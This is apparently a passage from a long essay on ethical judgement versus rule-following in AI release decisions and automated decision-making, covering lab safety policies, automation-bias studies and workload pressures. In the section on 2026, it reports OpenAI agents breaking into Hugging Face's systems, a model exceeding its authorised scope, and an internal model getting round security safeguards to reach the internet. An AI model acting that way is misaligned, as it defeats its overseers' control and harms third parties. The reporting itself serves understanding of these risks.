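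A novelist might ask a chatbot how a character could poison someone and get the reply "I can't help with that". Many annotators had chosen between answers to other questions, and the reward model had combined their choices, but nobody had considered the novelist's request. The "I" in the reply does not refer to anyone who made a decision. Elden calls this a "diffuse void", a silence where people expect a moral justification.

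Elden offers three signs of it, which OwnYourAI also lists: no named signatories, engineering words in place of moral ones, and aggregate metrics for harms. He gives the example of Google's Gemini, which produced historically inaccurate images in early 2024. Google called this a tuning problem, and Elden objects that this described a moral failure as a technical fault. In a later article, he sets out three requirements for responsibility: discreteness (somebody decides at an identifiable moment), authorship (the decision is theirs) and publicness (the public can see that it is theirs).

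Elden's remedy is an authorisation token, a record attached to each release of a model in which a named person publicly claims the decision as their own. Saparning's certificate would instead record that a system had passed its thresholds.

Anthropic's policy only partly fits the first of his signs. It identifies the decision-makers by job title, and anyone can look up the name of the chief executive. But the policy does not require either executive to sign a public statement for each release, and Risk Reports follow a separate timetable. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis for a public release only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. An outsider can therefore find out who answers for the company's general assessment of risk, but perhaps not when that person decided about a particular model, which a token would show.

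Technical vocabulary is a weaker sign that compliance has replaced ethical judgement. The policy is full of terms like "mitigations" and "threat models", but it also includes, in ordinary words, the moral question of whether benefits justify risks. Technical language can also express a moral reason. If a classifier misses a tenth of dangerous requests, that number may be the best reason not to release the model. Even if Google was right that tuning caused the false images, people could still ask who had decided what the tuning was for.

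Elden is right that developers describe harms in aggregate, but this matters less here than in the disability case, where the benefits program ignored a letter about a particular woman. A company whose model might help someone start a pandemic has no information about each possible victim, so it can only weigh the possible deaths together. Elden's complaint applies better to the novelist, who is a specific person with a reason for asking.

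Another weakness of a token is that people can sign it without thinking. *The Decision No One Authored*, a philosophy preprint, distinguishes control over what a system does from authorship of the "evaluative frame" that turns its operation into an action. An executive who signs a token controls the release, but may have taken the thresholds, the tests and the idea of acceptable risk from other people. An executive could also deliberate over a release for weeks without signing anything. A token would make it easier to find someone to question, but the questioner would still have to establish whether that person had exercised any judgement.

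### The case for deciding in advance

The best argument for thresholds is that people judge badly when a lot of money depends on the answer. By the time a model is ready for testing, the company has spent heavily on it, competitors are preparing their own, and the staff who built it want it to be safe. They can easily find reasons to dismiss a worrying result. On this view, a threshold written beforehand holds the company to a judgement it made calmly, before it knew which product would be delayed. An employee who objects can then cite the company's own rule instead of arguing the case again.

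That protection depends on the company keeping the rule even when doing so is expensive. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, left some leeway by providing for temporary measures to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" when the company could not implement the required safeguards immediately.

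In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the general pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic must match them. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

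Anthropic's reason for abandoning its pledge is that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. People can dispute that argument, but it is a moral reason stated publicly. It is also what a company under commercial pressure would like to believe, and advance commitments are supposed to guard against such conclusions. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it abandoned the pledge before having to act on it in that situation. Anthropic gave reasons for the change, as the test of reasons requires, but the episode counts heavily against the idea that a company can bind itself with a rule it is free to rewrite.

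Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap may retain some of the old policy's force. It lists public goals with dates, which the company describes as "not hard commitments". One goal was to develop an internal method of bypassing the company's own chemical and biological classifiers that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its rewards programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The public deadline may well have helped, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal. The goal also concerned how well the company tests its safeguards, so meeting it does not settle whether any given model is safe enough to release.

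### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites this incident and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Heath (2026) reported the same day in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level. It began releasing the model to selected customers two days later, and the public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

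The 2025 framework directed OpenAI to halt development of a model at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI appears to have followed a rule in classifying the model, because the label made its most valuable new product harder to sell. But the label could not determine which customers to trust or how many requests to block. OpenAI's leaders had to judge when the restrictions were good enough, and that judgement could still be affected by the commercial pressure that thresholds are meant to resist. The Hugging Face incident also makes it hard to tell how much the threshold contributed to the August pause.

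Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported later in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that its users had authorised. A model that exceeds its instructions does not fall neatly under any of the framework's three areas of dangerous capability, so this was probably a judgement made, though OpenAI may have applied some internal rule that outsiders have not seen. The company also paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI said that this pause had a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

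Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, although no incident had prompted it to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. It will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on more capable successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company had decided to require a higher safety standard than it met at the time, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

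This is the clearest case of judgement among these decisions. Anthropic's policy leaves the company free to pause even when it has not promised to, and here it did, which meets the test of refusing what is permitted. A named person also gave the reasons in public, so the decision had an author in Elden's sense. It is harder to assess how much the company sacrificed, because smaller-scale research continued during the delay, as UA.News notes, and the company had listed its shares on the stock market only eleven days before, so it had good reason to show that it was careful and in control.

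Judging by these cases, leading developers probably don't always treat a permission as enough. The cases can't show how often they do, because the news covers pauses but not ordinary releases after a passed test. OpenAI's pauses also came after its models had done something alarming. Stopping at that point takes less ethical judgement than noticing beforehand that the tests have left something out.

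Before any threshold applies, there is the question of whether a company should build such models at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls asking himself this early in his career and concluding that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If thezvi is right, a company could follow its framework scrupulously and still be doing something it should not do. Anthropic would have to face that possibility in a Risk Report's explanation of risks and benefits, which its own staff write.

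### What outside reviewers add

About once a year, Anthropic pays a third party to check whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", the kind of audit that Power criticised. The policy also provides for external reviewers who assess the evidence and reasoning in a Risk Report and publish their disagreements. Anthropic must arrange an external review of this kind only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust can request one at other times.

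These reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it and have 30 days to comment, so the executives may already have acted before the reviewers respond. Their criticism could embarrass the company but not stop a release. Amodei has proposed bringing outsiders in earlier as "embedded evaluators" with access like that of employees, and reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators might hear about doubts that never reach the final report.

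Governments have started to ask for outside checks too. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Companies that sign it agree to report on a model to the EU's AI Office by the time they release it and, with some exceptions, to have independent evaluators test it. They also agree to define in advance what risk they will accept, but they still decide for themselves whether a model's risk is acceptable.

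OpenAI has called for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, to give outsiders something to examine. Anthropic's policy now rests on the same idea. The company found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and asks instead for a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Lawyers would call this replacing a rule with a standard. A developer might argue, for example, that its model will not sabotage the company's work because it is not capable of doing so unnoticed, staff monitor it, and tests have found no tendency to deceive. A reviewer can challenge each premise, for instance by asking whether the model recognised that it was being tested or whether another AI system did the analysis.

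A safety case therefore leaves more room for ethical judgement than a list does, because an unforeseen objection can still defeat it. It also leaves more room for a company to persuade itself that its model is safe. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely over what counts as a good assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. According to UA.News, Amodei proposes legislation under which government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and a regulator could prohibit the release of one that was too dangerous. Someone with no stake in the product could then refuse its release, but executives might also come to treat the regulator's approval as sufficient.

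## Why people follow automated advice when it is wrong

A regulator's approval or the word "cleared" on a screen can replace judgement only if the people who see it stop looking further. Psychologists have studied one form of this, automation bias, since the 1990s, first in aviation and later in medicine. Their experiments leave little doubt that people sometimes give up a correct answer because a program gave a wrong one. How often this happens is much less certain, because estimates depend on how researchers count. People also make many mistakes by ignoring good advice.

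### How people stop checking

An official with forty files cannot read every page, so she reads closely where she expects to find a problem. Suppose she checks every recommendation from the benefits program at first, and over several months finds that nearly all are right. She learns that checking seldom changes the decision, so she checks less. This is a sensible use of her time as long as the program is right. Then it recommends refusing the woman who missed her assessment, and the official confirms the refusal without reading the hospital letter further down the file.

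Psychologists call this a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The official would make one if the program normally marked claimants who had been in hospital but failed to mark this woman, and the official therefore did not look for a letter.

Neither error requires the official to think the program is infallible. *Black Box Warning* quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who argued that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about all the information they have. The difference between the two errors matters for ethical judgement. An official who never opens the letter doesn't know about a reason in it, and a better screen layout might be enough to help her. If she reads the letter and still refuses because the program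 recommended refusal, she knows the reason but gives it no weight, which is closer to what critics mean by substitution.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained people's poor monitoring of automation mainly in terms of attention. If they are right, the problem should be worst when people have several things to do at once. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues note that researchers have also found automation bias in people with only one task, possibly because the automated output was hard to verify. For example, an official can read a letter in a few seconds but may need a morning of phone calls to check whether a hospital stay went unrecorded.

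If people learn from experience to trust a program, they should catch a smaller share of its errors as it becomes more accurate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an official handles 1,000 claims and notices every mistake in the files she checks. The program is wrong about 100 claims and she checks half the files, so about 50 wrong decisions go out. The agency then buys a better version, which is wrong about only 20 claims. She comes to trust it and checks one file in ten, so about 18 wrong decisions go out. Fewer claimants suffer, but the chance that she catches any given wrong recommendation has fallen from one in two to one in ten.

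A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the review and infers that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because people using automation of varying accuracy were also reminded from time to time that it can fail, which may have kept them alert.

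### How researchers count

Kahn and colleagues sort decisions into four outcomes, depending on whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement. The table records only what people did, so the labels can mislead. Someone who rejects good advice may distrust software or may be confident in her own answer, and a person who gives the same wrong answer as the program may have held it before seeing the advice. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds.

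Even then, the same behaviour can produce very different rates. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 written questions each about skin conditions. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a program built on a language model that displays passages from medical texts alongside its answers. They could then revise what they had written. Of the 736 resulting decisions, CORA was wrong in 92. In 48 of those 92 the physician had been right at first, and in 17 of the 48 the physician gave up the right answer. Those 17 decisions amount to:

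- 2.3% of all 736 decisions;
- 18.5% of the 92 decisions in which the advice was wrong;
- 35.4% of the 48 decisions in which the advice was wrong and the physician had been right.

The 2.3% measures the overall harm from the wrong advice, which is what a hospital manager would need to know. The 35.4% is more relevant to a patient whose physician has the right diagnosis and is about to read a wrong one. Both figures are correct, so a critic of automation can quote the higher one and a software company the lower one without misreporting the experiment.

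People sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one when they reconsider a question, even without bad advice. The physicians did this 23 times, and in six of those cases CORA had agreed with their original answer.

### How often trained people defer

Critics and defenders of human oversight both have reason to ask whether training and experience protect people from following wrong advice. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from a 2022 survey in nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

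In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by looking at the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of 516 rounds and the public in 9.0% of 1,592. Those totals seem to include rounds where the advice was right, because they are close to the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the easier rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

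The cadets were less than half as prone to the error on either count. West Point's training is an obvious explanation, but there are others. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the public's 52%, and they knew more about AI. Yet neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice after controlling for whether someone was a cadet or a member of the public. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people first used a chatbot during that time. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training made the difference.

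Even experienced medical specialists sometimes follow wrong automated advice. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI program. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of 25%, where the program's estimate was. In another 29, the program helped an expert correct an estimate that had been wrong.

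By that count the program did slightly more harm than good, but without time pressure the experts' average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 when they used it. Both results can hold because many estimates can improve a little without crossing the 25% line. Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560 assisted assessments) and note that earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. The 560 include assessments where the program was right, so the rate is a poor measure of how well an expert resists a wrong estimate. The study also had no group that repeated the task without AI. Estimates of this kind vary a good deal, so some experts would probably have crossed the line on a second attempt anyway.

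In one experiment, radiologists rated mammograms far less accurately when the advice they were given was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

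The mammogram results differ from the pathologists' partly because they cover only cases with wrong suggestions. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the inexperienced readers' mistakes on those 12 mammograms alone would come to about 24% of all 40, although some of those mistakes would have happened without any suggestion. The experiment also built up trust in an unusual way, by giving readers ten correct suggestions before the system began to be wrong 30% of the time. Few hospitals would keep using a system with that error rate, so the figures are better evidence that experienced people can defer to wrong advice than of how often they do so at work.

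Similar evidence comes from cases closer to ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* reports a study in which clinicians accepted a program's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Patients received unnecessary drugs as a result in 10% of cases.

Language models raise the question again, because they give advice in fluent prose and physicians can ask them about anything. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a randomised trial of physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The resulting preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares physicians who saw erroneous recommendations with physicians who saw error-free ones. All of them had training in AI and could choose whether to use the model. In their survey of earlier work, Chanda and colleagues report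 that flawed suggestions lowered accuracy in a study of this kind, despite the training. This suggests that the AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since these physicians had more preparation than an on-screen warning provides. However, the comparison with error-free advice cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice.

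### What makes wrong advice convincing

People in these experiments responded to signs that the advice was reliable, but those signs were sometimes misleading. In the skin experiment, the physicians judged whether each passage that CORA displayed supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and no passage seemed to support it, physicians whose initial answer was right kept it in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one passage seemed supportive, they kept it in only 8 of 23. A passage could be about the right disease and drug without showing that CORA's answer was correct.

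Hospitals and software companies often present such citations as a safeguard, because a physician can read the source and check. Chanda and colleagues conclude that "the cue that is meant to enable scrutiny can instead substitute for it", but their numbers are small. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. To settle which came first, an experiment would have to vary the citations at random. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a similar randomised study of explanations by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and adding visual explanations did not solve the problem.

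The aircraft experiment tested the sign most relevant to compliance. Some participants read that their adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others read that it was still being tested. Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the advice was correct, so participants in the experiment could not use the description to tell which recommendations to trust. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%). Among the public, the rates were almost the same (11.7% against 11.4%).

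Kahn and colleagues view the cadets' reaction favourably because the cadets adjusted their confidence to the evidence. That is fair, since tested systems usually are more reliable outside a laboratory. But the label resembles the permission in the disability case, and it influenced the better-trained group. A general assurance about a system can evidently make trained people more willing to change their answer in a particular case. The effect was modest, however, and the cadets still kept their first answer more than nine times out of ten. They also treated AI and human advisers similarly, which suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias is ordinary deference to a colleague who sounds qualified.

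People's attitudes and the effort of rejecting advice also affect whether they follow it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, and four of the seven tables used to measure performance came with a wrong one. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them reject fewer suggestions and miss more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for the other half. Rejecting advice at work may be harder than typing in a figure, so the result may not hold there.

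Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those who liked it. This doesn't show that agencies should hire sceptics, because suspicion helped more in this experiment than it would with a decent benefits program. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have judged 57% of them correctly, and someone who accepted everything only 43%. If a program were wrong once in twenty cases, accepting everything would score 95% and rejecting everything 5%.

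The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that people quickly learn to trust automated advice. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference either. Three examples may be too few to create the trust that an official builds up over months, or people may already have had firm opinions about AI.

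Time pressure had a mixed effect on the pathologists, who faced a ten-second countdown for half the images. They changed right answers to wrong ones 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. This is weak evidence because there were so few cases, but Rosbach and colleagues also found that the pathologists moved further towards the program's estimates overall when they had less time.

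### When people ignore good advice

The main contrary finding is algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite 2015 research by Berkeley Dietvorst and others, who found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans overall. Both this finding and the account of trust that grows until nobody checks can be true if people learn only from the errors they notice. An official who sees the program make an absurd mistake may distrust it for months, but one who has stopped checking sees no mistakes, so has no reason to start checking again.

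Ignoring good advice can do more damage than following bad advice. In the skin experiment, CORA was right in 171 decisions that the physician had first got wrong, and in 61 of those the physician did not adopt the correct answer. Physicians gave up a right answer for bad advice 17 times. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help, but they would have reached 87.5% by copying its every answer. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the question.

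A randomised trial published in 2024 had a similar result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with their usual resources and half also had access to a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. That model is now old, but *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial in which physicians working with AI also did not clearly outperform the AI alone, although they did better than physicians with conventional resources.

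Some of this may not be aversion, since a physician can get little from a language model because she asks it the wrong question or never thinks to ask. The aircraft experiment may also overstate algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were far more averse than biased. But they counted people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it. If the totals include every easier round with AI advice, someone who was right from the start, received advice that agreed and kept her answer would count as averse, and the true rate could be much lower. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

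Rejecting correct automated advice can kill people, just as following wrong advice can. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

These findings rule out the simplest version of the critics' third premise, that people treat whatever the software recommends as enough. They don't show that people who reject advice are exercising ethical judgement. The Dutch official who saw a student arrive by car also used his own judgement, which was bad.

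### Factual mistakes and questions of fairness

Nearly all these tasks have a right answer, such as whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, or what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. Someone who follows wrong advice on such a task has made a factual mistake, which is not the same as letting the advice replace their ethical judgement. A factual mistake can still ruin an ethical decision. For example, a conscientious official who wrongly believes that a claimant didn't turn up may refuse her for what looks like a good reason.

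In the greenhouse gas experiment, participants corrected 82% of the errors that involved a misspelt or invented number, and about 77% of those that took a figure from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31% of the errors that could not be recognised without understanding the accounting rules, probably because the rules were difficult rather than because participants left interpretation to the machine. On one table, the suggestion was correct but hard to verify, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. If participants had been deferring to the machine, most would have accepted it.

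Only one of these experiments asked people to make choices that bore on fairness. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

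About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received recommendations from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two programs equally often, so a plain warning that a program might discriminate did not make them follow it less. However, their pay gave them a reason to follow any program that predicted performance. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair program and became discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair one did not reduce bias over nationality.

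Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe the professionals as averse to algorithms. Even when a program graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more if they had always followed the program. The generic program influenced any single choice only weakly, but enough to change which group lost out. An agency that looked only at how often its staff overrode the software would have seen plenty of disagreement and could have missed the discrimination.

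EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim but gives less support to the second, because it had no group in which a program decided alone. The generic program would have applied its own grades every time. People often departed from those grades, so they may have reduced the effect of its bias, even while adding some of their own.

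The results also allow a rough version of the hospital letter test of whether a reason keeps its effect. Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Those preferences influenced their choices about as much with either program as with none, so the programs moved decisions in one direction without displacing the professionals' own preferences. That is evidence against substitution, but it gives little reassurance about unaided judgement, because those preferences included a liking for applicants of their own nationality. A closer test would give the professionals a moral reason that the program had left out, which none of these experiments did.

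The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals. The participants thought they were better than software at judging an individual's circumstances, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. They also saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

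## How workload, targets and override rules discourage disagreement

The professionals who put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness were speaking in interviews and workshops, without time pressure or risk to their jobs. Both pressures are common at work, so an employee who believes a recommendation is wrong may still follow it, for reasons that have little to do with how much she trusts software.

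If the official with forty files works seven hours, she has ten and a half minutes for each. Phoning a hospital to confirm a claimant's stay might take half an hour, the time she has for about three other claimants. Suppose also that her manager counts closed files, that she has to write a justification whenever she rejects a recommendation, and that someone will ask who approved the payment if a claim turns out to be false. If she accepts a wrong recommendation to refuse a claim, the claimant may appeal or simply go without, and the official will probably never hear about it. Under those conditions it is sensible for her to phone the hospital only when she already strongly suspects an error, even if she cares about claimants and knows that the program makes mistakes.

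Training about automation bias would not help her much, because she isn't mistaken about the program. Her managers could help her by changing the caseload, the target or the form. The critics' fourth premise, that organisations impose extra work or penalties on people who depart from a permission, therefore needs evidence other than the experiments on trust, in which most participants faced little or no extra work or penalty for rejecting advice.

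### Too little time for each case

In an investigation for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) described a case manager at naviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation care for American health insurers. The case manager normally had 27 patients, but had 40 in one recent week. Each patient needed someone to gather records, attend meetings and talk to the family. A 40-hour week spent entirely on this work would allow about 89 minutes for each of 27 patients, or 60 minutes for each of 40.

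An hour a week is enough to read the notes of a patient who is recovering as expected, but not to argue with a manager about one who isn't. Time spent arguing also leaves less for other patients. "No one can be that fast and that effective," the case manager said. A heavy workload therefore makes people careless and also makes it harder to disagree than to agree, because agreeing with a predicted discharge date takes almost no time.

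The physicians who reviewed these cases were apparently short of time too. When staff complained in 2021 that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company did not know of this complaint and that it trained its reviewers to read every document.

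Cigna, another American insurer, faced a more extreme accusation. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on refusing the mismatched claims in batches. At that rate, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours if doctors spent ten minutes on each.

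Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests and involves no artificial intelligence. It also said nobody goes without care because of the process, since it takes place after treatment, but that does not prevent a patient from receiving a bill.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if ProPublica's figure is right, the disagreement is about whether these claims needed reading. Cigna can argue that somebody exercised judgement when drawing up the list of accepted tests. That may be a fair defence when a clinic has entered the wrong code for a cheap test. But if the judgement was made then, the doctor's signature serves little purpose except to satisfy laws or contracts that require a physician's decision.

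#### Speed in military targeting

Armed forces use targeting software largely to save time, but a hurried decision can kill people. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive sets no minimum time for considering a target. As with the narrow reading of the AI Act's oversight rule, the requirement is mainly about design, so a weapon can allow judgement that its operators have no time to exercise.

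The American military's Maven Smart System is decision-support software that combines data from many sensors and helps staff identify targets, which commanders then approve or reject. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that, before 2026, an American unit of 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person using Maven dealt with a hundred times as many as each person in the 2003 cell. According to press reports they cite, US Central Command used Maven in the 2026 war against Iran to give senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. Kahn and colleagues describe such software as a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period.

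These figures measure how fast staff prepared a decision, not how long anyone thought about it. A commander who gets the information in five minutes instead of a day could spend the rest of the day deliberating. The number of targets suggests that the military used at least some of the time saved to strike more of them, but the press reports do not establish how much attention each strike received.

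The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *On the new demise of ethics*, argues that AI's emphasis on speed is "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation". In her view, the laws of war were never meant as a procedural checklist, and people who decide to kill must wrestle with their responsibility for it. Schwarz offers no data on how officers deliberate, and a slow process with 2,000 staff can be thoughtless too. Her argument is more persuasive about which questions rushed officers have no time to consider. In a minute, an officer may be able to check whether a target is on an approved list, but probably can't also consider whether the strike is worth the deaths it is likely to cause.

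Accounts conflict on how closely officers reviewed targets when using Lavender, an Israeli military program, in the war in Gaza. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine. He reported that the program had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

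Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of decisions made in seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting, they write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They make this point in a footnote and do not examine the evidence.

The two accounts overlap. If commanders decided that a low level of confidence was enough, an officer who approved a target quickly may have been following their policy faithfully. Someone higher up would then have made the ethical judgement when choosing how many mistaken killings to accept, and the officer's few seconds would result from that choice. Outsiders cannot establish how long officers took without the military's records. The West Point experiment is little help here, because nobody was pressing the cadets for the next target.

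### Targets tied to the software's prediction

Workload makes disagreement slow, and a performance target can also make it count against the employee. The best-documented example involves nH Predict, a program that naviHealth's case managers use. It estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with records of six million earlier patients. Its main users are insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older and disabled people.

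Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, went into a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The program estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying. According to Ross and Herman, medical notes from that June recorded that her pain was at the top of the scale and that she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director had cited the 16.6-day estimate and said she had recovered enough to leave.

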